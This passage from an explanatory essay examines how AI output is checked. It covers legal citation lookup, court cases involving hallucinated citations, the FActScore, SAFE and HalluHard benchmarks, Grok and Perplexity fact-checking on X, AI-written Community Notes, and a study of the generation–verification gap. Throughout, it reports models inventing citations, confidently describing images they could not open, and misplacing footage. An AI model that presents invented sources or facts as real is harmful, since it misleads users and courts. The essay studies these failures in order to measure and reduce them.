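Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Its Citation Lookup tool takes a citation and opens the corresponding case. A version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations and flags those it cannot find. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup establishes only that a case exists. Finding out whether the case supports the point it is cited for requires reading it carefully.

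Even checking that a case exists takes some care. The fake *Holliday* was cited to volume 738, page 1153 of the Federal Reporter, Second Series, and anyone who looked up only those numbers would find a real decision, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. The name has to match too, but the same name can be written in different ways. The LawNext review *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a similar tool that marked a real case invalid because the citation had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had the full name. The reviewer was happy to accept some false alarms if the tool caught fakes. The tool did not check statutes, regulations or law review articles.

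Once the lookup has opened the opinion, the reader can easily check a quotation by searching the text for it. Checking whether the decision is still good law is harder but partly mechanical. Lawyers use a citator, a database that records when later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators have existed for decades, and Free Law Project is building a free one. Citators work because the rulings that determine a decision's legal authority are on record. No comparable register lists the medical papers or history books that have turned out to be wrong.

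The remaining check is whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, and recent complaints suggest that failures of this kind are now a large part of the problem. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations In Legal Briefs* (2026) reports that a court filing in early 2026 flagged several misleading citations by the American law firm Gordon Rees, though nobody had established that AI produced them. In October 2025 the firm had admitted filing a brief full of AI hallucinations, and in December it received a reprimand for citations that "do not support the specific explanatory phrase". If the case behind such a citation is real, checking that it exists will not reveal the error.

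Hicks describes controlled tests by the legal AI company Harvey that found similar problems. Even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside. They also conceded points the client did not need to concede, an error that checking citations would not catch.

Courts have begun to write citation checks into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change requiring filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". At a minimum, then, the cited authorities must exist. What else the rule requires depends on how judges interpret "accurately".

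### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. In June 2026 it listed about 1,600 cases from 35 countries (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). By 12 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal technology company. Most decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

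*AI Hallucination Cases*, a list kept by Charlotin, covers cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations but sometimes other invented content. Charlotin also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

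The total therefore counts decisions rather than false citations, so *Mata*, with its six invented cases, would add one. The total also cannot be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. The database misses any invented citation that went unnoticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about it. It probably misses misdescribed cases more often than invented ones, because misdescriptions are harder to spot.

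The rise of more than a third in about four months is hard to interpret for the same reasons. People may be filing more fake citations, but opponents and judges have also learned to look for them, and volunteers contribute to the list. The rise is good evidence that the problem continued after the publicity around *Mata*, but it is little help in estimating how likely a given AI-assisted brief is to contain a fake citation.

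### Checking a long answer one claim at a time

A legal brief cites its sources, but a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question may contain dozens of factual statements with no citations. Some may be true and others false, so labelling the whole answer "true" or "false" is not much use. Researchers have automated the checking in three steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims. The sentence "In *Varghese*, decided in 2019, the Eleventh Circuit held that bankruptcy pauses the time limit" contains at least four: that the case exists, that this court decided it, that it did so in 2019, and that it held what the sentence states.
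2. The program searches for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web.
3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or not supported.

The score is the fraction of claims that are supported. A language model carries out much of this procedure, but the procedure is still more independent than Schwartz's question to ChatGPT because the verdict depends partly on documents that the model being tested did not write.

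In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, an early system that became a model for later ones, and tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. Human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. The automatic version estimated such scores with an error of less than 2%. This error applies to the overall score, where wrongly accepting a false claim can cancel out wrongly rejecting a true one, so it does not mean that 98% of the individual labels were right.

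In 2024 Wei and colleagues presented SAFE, a program that checks claims by sending its own queries to Google. On about 16,000 claims, it agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If that sample is typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE labelled about 93% of the claims correctly (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). The second assumption is generous, because a misleading web page could lead both SAFE and an annotator to the same wrong label.

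Claim-by-claim scoring also lets a model raise its score by writing less, since an answer with one safe statement gets 100%. And a claim can lose its meaning when taken out of its paragraph. For example, a tool that checks code might search the web for a function, find nothing and report a hallucination, even though the code defined that function a few lines earlier.

### HalluHard

*HalluHard*, a benchmark from February 2026, addresses both weaknesses and makes the task harder. It has 950 seed questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each question starts a conversation, and the researchers generate two follow-up questions, so every model answers three times per conversation. Models must give an in-text citation for each factual assertion, so the checker has a specific source to open.

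To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 seed questions in each of the legal, research and medical areas. They drew five claims at random from each response, or fewer if it contained fewer, for up to 1,500 claims per area for each model. Using a fixed sample removes much of the advantage of short answers. The judging program searched the web repeatedly, opened full texts, including PDFs, and assessed whether the cited material supported each claim. For coding, it read the whole response and marked it as a hallucination if it found an invented package, installation step or function call. The coding rate is based on 600 whole responses, so it is not directly comparable with the other three rates.

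The paper compares two models with and without web search. The figures show the percentage of claims that the judge marked as hallucinated, or the percentage of responses in the case of coding, so lower is better.

| Model | Legal cases, without → with search | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |
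| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

These models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. Larger and newer models also generally did better within the study. The average rate without search fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to 71.8% for the standard GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning.

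A "hallucination" here is a claim that its cited source does not support, so some hallucinations may be true. A false claim passes if the model cites a web page that contains the same mistake, because the judge does not check whether the source is right.

In the three areas that required citations, later answers were worse than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The researchers suggest that the model builds on its own mistakes because it receives the whole conversation each time. Schwartz's request to "show me more cases" was this kind of follow-up. In coding, later answers were better, apparently because conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left the model less to invent.

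Extended reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. The rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed within two points of 45% at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make an error.

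A separate experiment with 350 short questions tested when models decline to answer. Some questions were about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. The proposed explanation is that an obscure paper appears in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile, which fits the account of guessing in the previous section.

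### Does search help?

On average, search reduced the hallucination rate in *HalluHard*, by about half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose with search in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance even if every claim or response were statistically independent, and claims from the same conversation are not. So the results give little reason to think that search makes a model worse, though they do suggest that GPT-5.2 gained nothing from it on legal cases.

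UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that fetch documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates measure the error that remained with retrieval, so they are compatible with *HalluHard*, which sounds more optimistic because it measures how much error search removed. Even in *HalluHard*, the best configuration with search still failed on about 30% of its claims.

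*HalluHard* separates two kinds of failure on its research questions. In a reference failure, the cited source cannot be verified, and in a content-grounding failure, it does not support the claim. Giving the models search reduced reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Content-grounding failures fell by a smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

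These categories overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the minimum share of claims whose reference is sound but does not support them. For GPT-5.2 this minimum was 45.7% without search and 45.2% with it. So nearly all of its improvement on these questions came from citing real papers, and it misdescribed papers about as often with search as without. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut the minimum by about half, from 45.3% to 22.5%.

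A practical reason, according to the researchers, is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. The models may therefore have cited papers they had not read in full. GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited far more encyclopaedic sources, which are presumably easier to open. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from its choice of sources and partly from more careful reading.

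For news, the main difficulty seems to be finding sources. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested six models with web search on questions about the news and found that locating the relevant reports was the weakest step (*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*). The two results are compatible, since a news article is usually easy to open once a model has found it, while a model can often find a paper's title without easily getting at its contents. Better search would help with the news questions, but GPT-5.2 had already found real papers for most of its research claims and needed to read them.

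## "@grok is this true?": language models as fact-checkers on X

Since March 2025, users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply to any post. Grok answers publicly in the same thread. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months there.

Unlike ChatGPT in *Mata*, Grok usually checks a claim that someone else wrote, and it can search the web and X for evidence. A false rumour that fills the search results can still mislead it.

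In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot with an account on X, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had done in earlier research.

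In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X and classed 17.8% as requests for verification. Their sample covered all languages and they defined verification differently, so this figure doesn't contradict the 7.6%. Most answers reached few people, and 76.8% of users asked Grok only once.

People were still asking Grok to check claims in early 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 10% of the replies from January and February that asked Grok "is this true", "is this correct" or to fact-check something. The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies nearly half a million in two months from these few phrases alone.

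### What Grok answered

Wack and Warren used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort Grok's verdicts as true, false, mixed or declined. Among 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Of the 19,042 posts it called true or false, it called 51.4% true.

Wack and Warren conclude that people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, a useful corrective to the idea that fact-checking mainly means debunking. But their conclusion depends on Grok's verdicts being roughly right, because a bot that picked true or false at random would also have called about half the posts true.

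To check whether Grok's verdicts were random, the researchers had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, Perplexity found 84.2% of the posts Grok had rated true to be accurate, compared with only 20.2% of those Grok had rated false. Random verdicts would have produced about the same share in both groups. However, both systems search the web, so they could share some errors.

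Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence, so about seven in ten answers gave readers no specific source to check.

### When the experts disagree

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Grok's ratings of 100 posts agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the developer API agreed more closely with the fact-checkers than the Grok bot on X did.

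The fifth and newest version, from September 2026, adds two authors, Lin and Pennycook, and has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. In Wack and Warren's account of its results, the number of requests is now 1,555,275, and three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, the margin of error on Grok's figure is about four to seven points, so the remaining 1.4-point gap could easily be chance.

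It would be a mistake to read 57.9% as Grok's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that every post is simply true or false, that each fact-checker picks the right label with probability a, and that their errors are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this equal to 0.593 gives a ≈ 0.72. Even a bot that was right about every post would then agree with a fact-checker only 72% of the time. Agreement of 57.9% would mean that Grok was right about roughly 68% of the posts.

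In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. If fact-checkers tend to make the same mistake, a model that also makes it will agree with them more often than one that gets the answer right. Many disagreements may also involve no error, since two people can accept every fact about a misleading post and still differ over whether to call it "false" or "partly true".

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the middle of the scale. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on only 13.6% did one rate the post "true" and the other "false". On the remaining third, they differed by less. A similar pattern appeared when two people read 100 of Grok's answers for Wack and Warren and recorded the verdict in each. They agreed on 84% of the answers overall and on 99% of those that both had classed as true or false. They disagreed about what counts as mixed even though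 they had the simpler task of classifying Grok's text rather than checking the posts.

The result on 188 posts still suggests that Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often, on average, as another fact-checker does. But Grok may make different kinds of mistakes. The averages could match even if the fact-checkers disagree mainly about borderline posts while Grok also gets some easy ones wrong. Grok's agreement rate on posts where all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict would be more revealing.

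An expert's verdict is also stronger evidence when it rests on something others can inspect. If a fact-checker finds a video's original upload from 2022, anyone can see that the video doesn't show an attack in 2026, so agreeing with the verdict is close to agreeing with the facts. But whether two people agree that a politician's statistic is "mostly true" depends more on whether they apply the rating scale in the same way.

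The accuracy of these verdicts matters because they can change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a bot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which bot had written the fact-check, reactions to Grok's split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

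People also follow bad fact-checks. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 participants rate their trust in political headlines, question a chatbot about them and then rate their trust again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 with web search, and the researchers gave it either a left-leaning or right-leaning slant. Trust generally moved in the right direction when the chatbot was right, even if its slant differed from the participant's politics. But trust also shifted significantly when the chatbot was wrong or its answer was inconclusive.

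### Giving the model a fact-check to read

A model's verdict depends heavily on the text it is given beforehand. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. PolitiFact uses six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). The models had to choose one of these labels or answer "not enough information".

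In one condition, each model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. In another, it also received documents, a technique called retrieval.

1. They collected PolitiFact's articles and had an older model, GPT-3.5, summarise each in a paragraph. This gave 24,451 usable summaries.
2. A small model converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The embeddings went into a database.
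3. For each claim, the program made an embedding of a sentence of the form "*speaker* claimed *statement*". It then fetched the three, six or nine summaries with the closest embeddings.
4. The program put those summaries into the prompt along with the claim, and the model chose a label and justified it.

DeVerna and colleagues scored the models by macro F1. To calculate it for one label, such as "false", we need two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the claims the model called false that PolitiFact also called false. Recall, R, is the share of the claims PolitiFact called false that the model called false too. The two combine into

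F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

This prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims in the final test "false". A program that answered "false" every time would match PolitiFact on 31% of the claims, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08, because it would score zero on the other five labels.

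The table shows macro F1 for some of the models. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers did not test.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With six summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
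| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Given only the claim, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label 27% of the time, less often than the program that always answers "false". The score is low partly because the scale has six labels and a near miss counts as wrong. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when researchers reduced the labels to true and false.

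Reasoning added 0.06 on average, but Google's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one. Search greatly helped OpenAI's models but made Google's worse. The Google models almost never cited a web page, so they may not have found anything useful. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably search much better.

The summaries had by far the largest effect. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's account of the study, highlights a rise from 0.27 to 0.90 and describes the setup that scored 0.90 as the best, although GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached 0.92.

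However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries in the prompt included one of PolitiFact's own article on that claim. A program that recognised the right summary and copied its label could therefore match PolitiFact 98% of the time without weighing any evidence. The models did somewhat worse. GPT-4o with search and summaries matched 92% of the labels, and most of the others matched between 80% and 87%.

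So the jump to 0.90 mainly reflects a model's ability to find the relevant fact-check among six and report its conclusion. This is useful because false claims often circulate for years after someone has debunked them, but it is much more like looking up a case in CourtListener than investigating a claim.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't show this, because the models always received the evidence and the verdict together. A fairer test would give models only the evidence. Deleting the final verdict from the summaries would not be enough, because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion.

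When GPT-4o had search but no summaries, 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so part of the gain from search probably came from finding the published verdict.

Even with the answer in the prompt, GPT-4o with search correctly labeled only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims. It seems to have labeled most of the others "false". The two labels differ in whether a claim is ridiculous, which evidence about the claim can't easily settle.

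A new claim has no matching article, so a model should answer "not enough information." The models often gave a verdict even when the right summary was missing, and they sometimes answered "not enough information" when it was there. Retrieval found the right summary for about 97% of the claims in the test, so this weakness barely affected the main scores.

### Before anyone has published a fact-check

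In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was fact-checking. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

Many of these questions concerned the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far more common and spread far more widely than in earlier conflicts. Grok misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack, and made the same mistake with footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, but dated it to October 2024 and named a street and the Israeli outlet that had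 supposedly first posted the footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described similar problems during the previous conflict between Israel and Iran.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. The list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and a single entry can cover several models. The claims were also unusually hard, because fact-checkers had chosen them as misleading and worth an article. Results were better on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

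OpenAI and Google objected to how Full Fact ran the first test. OpenAI said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The objection is serious because 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern images or videos, which a model may not have been able to open. That would explain why ChatGPT described a fake picture of a rally in Wigan as a car boot sale. But when a model can't open a picture, its answer should state this, and a confident description of the picture is a hallucination.

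Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had already published its articles by then. The website's answers may show that Gemini can find a debunking, but not that it would have been right before one was published.

Full Fact's second round of questions shows how much publication can change models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window corrected its answer, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when correcting other answers. Two Gemini models still identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then gave the wrong answer on whether he was the mayor.

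A more favourable result fits the same pattern. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The testers used stories already known to be false, so the chatbots could probably find published corrections for many of them.

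### Community Notes written by a model

X also has a volunteer fact-checking system called Community Notes, in which contributors write short notes with sources and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note.

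In September 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one and ran it for three months. The program received posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading, along with any images or video stills. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note. The program skipped 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

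Raters preferred the model's notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 on average and the model's notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Helpfulness ratings don't measure truth. Raters who criticized a note could tag it as incorrect, and they did so about equally often for the model's notes (24.0%) and the human ones (22.6%). The clearest differences were that raters were more likely to credit the model's notes with good sources and unbiased language, and less likely to call them argumentative. They were also more likely to say the model's notes weren't needed, often because the model had treated a joke as a serious claim. So the study gives good evidence that many readers found the model's notes more useful, but little evidence that the notes were more accurate.

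X displayed 13.1% of the model's notes and 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this gap largely to timing. The program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so human notes often appeared first and collected more ratings, which raises a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher, though the difference in how many would qualify for display was not significant.

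Differences between the two studies help reconcile these results with Full Fact's. Li and Bakker's program could look at images and could decline to respond, as it did for more than a third of the posts. It also competed with volunteers, whereas Full Fact measured chatbots against the findings of professionals. Its advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated content, which made up much of Full Fact's list. Li and Bakker suggest adding tools such as reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture.

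The growth of AI-written notes also makes Community Notes less useful as an independent check on chatbots. Indicator found that AI programs wrote about 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. By May, eight bots were writing half of all notes, according to a later report that Li and Bakker cite. Some human-written notes depend on a chatbot too, with 2.6% of those in Li and Bakker's sample citing Grok.

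## Invented facts taught to a model: is checking easier than answering?

In 2026 three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, taught eight language models that an invented drug, Hoibalbali, cures an invented disease, Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers wanted to know whether a model can recognise a proposed answer as right before it can give that answer itself.

The chatbots that checked posts on X could search the web first. A model without search has only its weights, so it may be unable to judge an answer it couldn't have supplied. The Is-It-Valid bound leaves this open, because it allows a model to judge facts much better than it writes them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this difference, which they call the generation–verification gap.

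The researchers invented the facts because nobody can say how often a real one appeared in a model's training data. Companies rarely publish that data, and the public corpora are so large that counting every mention of a fact is close to impossible. An invented drug appears nowhere in the earlier training data, so the researchers control every sentence about it that the model is trained on.

The researchers made up 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and religion, and had a language model write ten differently worded sentences for each. They then further trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), a small one with 3 to 4 billion weights and a larger one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text contained only statements, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". After each pass through the text, the researchers asked the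 models to name the cure and to judge whether right and wrong candidate answers were correct.

A model that agreed with any claim about Hoibalbali would seem to have learned the fact. To rule this out, Davidson and colleagues also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria. They also asked each yes-or-no question in two forms, whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. Results on the malaria-type questions hardly changed during training, so the models had not merely learned to agree with any claim about Hoibalbali.

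### Scoring answers and verdicts

The generation score, G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. The verification score, V, also depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

V = (1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose a model is tested on 100 facts and answers 30 correctly, so G = 0.30. When given a proposed answer to check, it accepts the right answer for 90 of the facts and rejects a wrong one for 70. If half of the proposed answers are wrong, V = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80.

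Subtracting 0.30 from 0.80 would overstate the model's advantage at checking, because guessing raises the checking score, V, much more than the answering score, G. Tossing a coin gives V = 0.50, while guessing the name of a cure gives G close to zero. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score, which subtracts from V what a program would get by always giving the more common verdict. Here the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

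The correction also shows that a model's usefulness as a checker depends on how often its users' proposals are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, the same model gets V = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88. A program that always answered "correct" would get 0.90, so the corrected score is −0.02.

### What the models learned, forgot and failed to replace

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, a model could judge candidate answers with accuracy well above chance but generate almost none of the correct answers itself. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

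One likely reason is that the model chooses between only two words when it gives a verdict, but must produce an unfamiliar name token by token when it answers. A weak link between "Hoibalbali" and "Axzazari" may be enough to get the verdict right but not to produce the name.

Verification also held up better under later training. After the models were trained on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia, their ability to name the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in larger models and in models trained on the invented facts for longer.

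In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence, then continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer to open questions. But when asked to judge each answer, they accepted the new one and still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It could arise because the training sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, a journalist writing about a new prime minister has little reason to add that the previous one no longer holds the office.

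These were fairly small models, and they learned the facts from short, clear sentences after their original training. The experiment shows that exposure alone can produce the gap. It doesn't show how many mentions a commercial model would need during pretraining.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Because Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, they chose three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of press coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. To make wrong candidates, they shifted the index by up to 2% and the scores by up to ten points, and changed two of the five main lottery numbers.

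The pattern resembled the one in the small models. For old or little-reported events, the models could neither give the answer nor judge whether a given answer was correct. With more coverage they could judge answers, and with even more they could also give them. They never fully reached that last stage for lottery numbers from any year. The table averages the results over the three kinds of record, with the models at a low reasoning setting.

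| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, but here they calculate it without correcting for chance. GPT-5.4 nano's verdicts were right 39% of the time and its answers 0%, a gap of 39 points. Random guessing would have given the right verdict about 50% of the time, so this model had no real ability to verify these facts.

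For larger models, the gap between checking and answering can be useful. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games of that period, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% of such disputes and only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 2%. In the remaining 27% or so, it accepts both scores or rejects both. If asked for the score directly, the model would give Alice's only half the time, though its wrong answers would usually be a third score rather than Bob's.

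Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, is weaker evidence than their separate error rates suggest. Both models accepted the false value of the share index in 3.0% of cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 0.9%. Some of this overlap presumably comes from dates that are hard for any model.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from low to medium did not help it remember the facts, and it still gave the right answer 45% of the time. When checking answers, it accepted more right ones (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%).

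Several models sensibly declined to name old lottery numbers, but none declined to judge a proposed set. In one reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a set from 2002 by the type of prompt rather than by anything about the draw. It accepted the set after reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the record.

### Why a puzzle is easier to check than a lottery number

Checking can also be easier than answering because it takes less computation. A satisfiability (SAT) problem lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and asks for a combination of true and false values that meets all of them. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion possible combinations, but checking one only requires testing it against each condition. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems of this kind are far harder to solve than to check. Davidson and colleagues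 call this difference a computational gap.

In a SAT problem, the question contains everything needed to check an answer. A model that misses a condition while searching may well notice it while checking, so the check can be fairly independent of the search even though the same weights do both. But a question about Blue Striped Axzazari contains nothing that helps a model work out the cure. The model has to rely on having seen the fact often enough in training, and if its memory is wrong, its answer and its verdict on that answer are both likely to be wrong.

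### Can a model correct its own answers?

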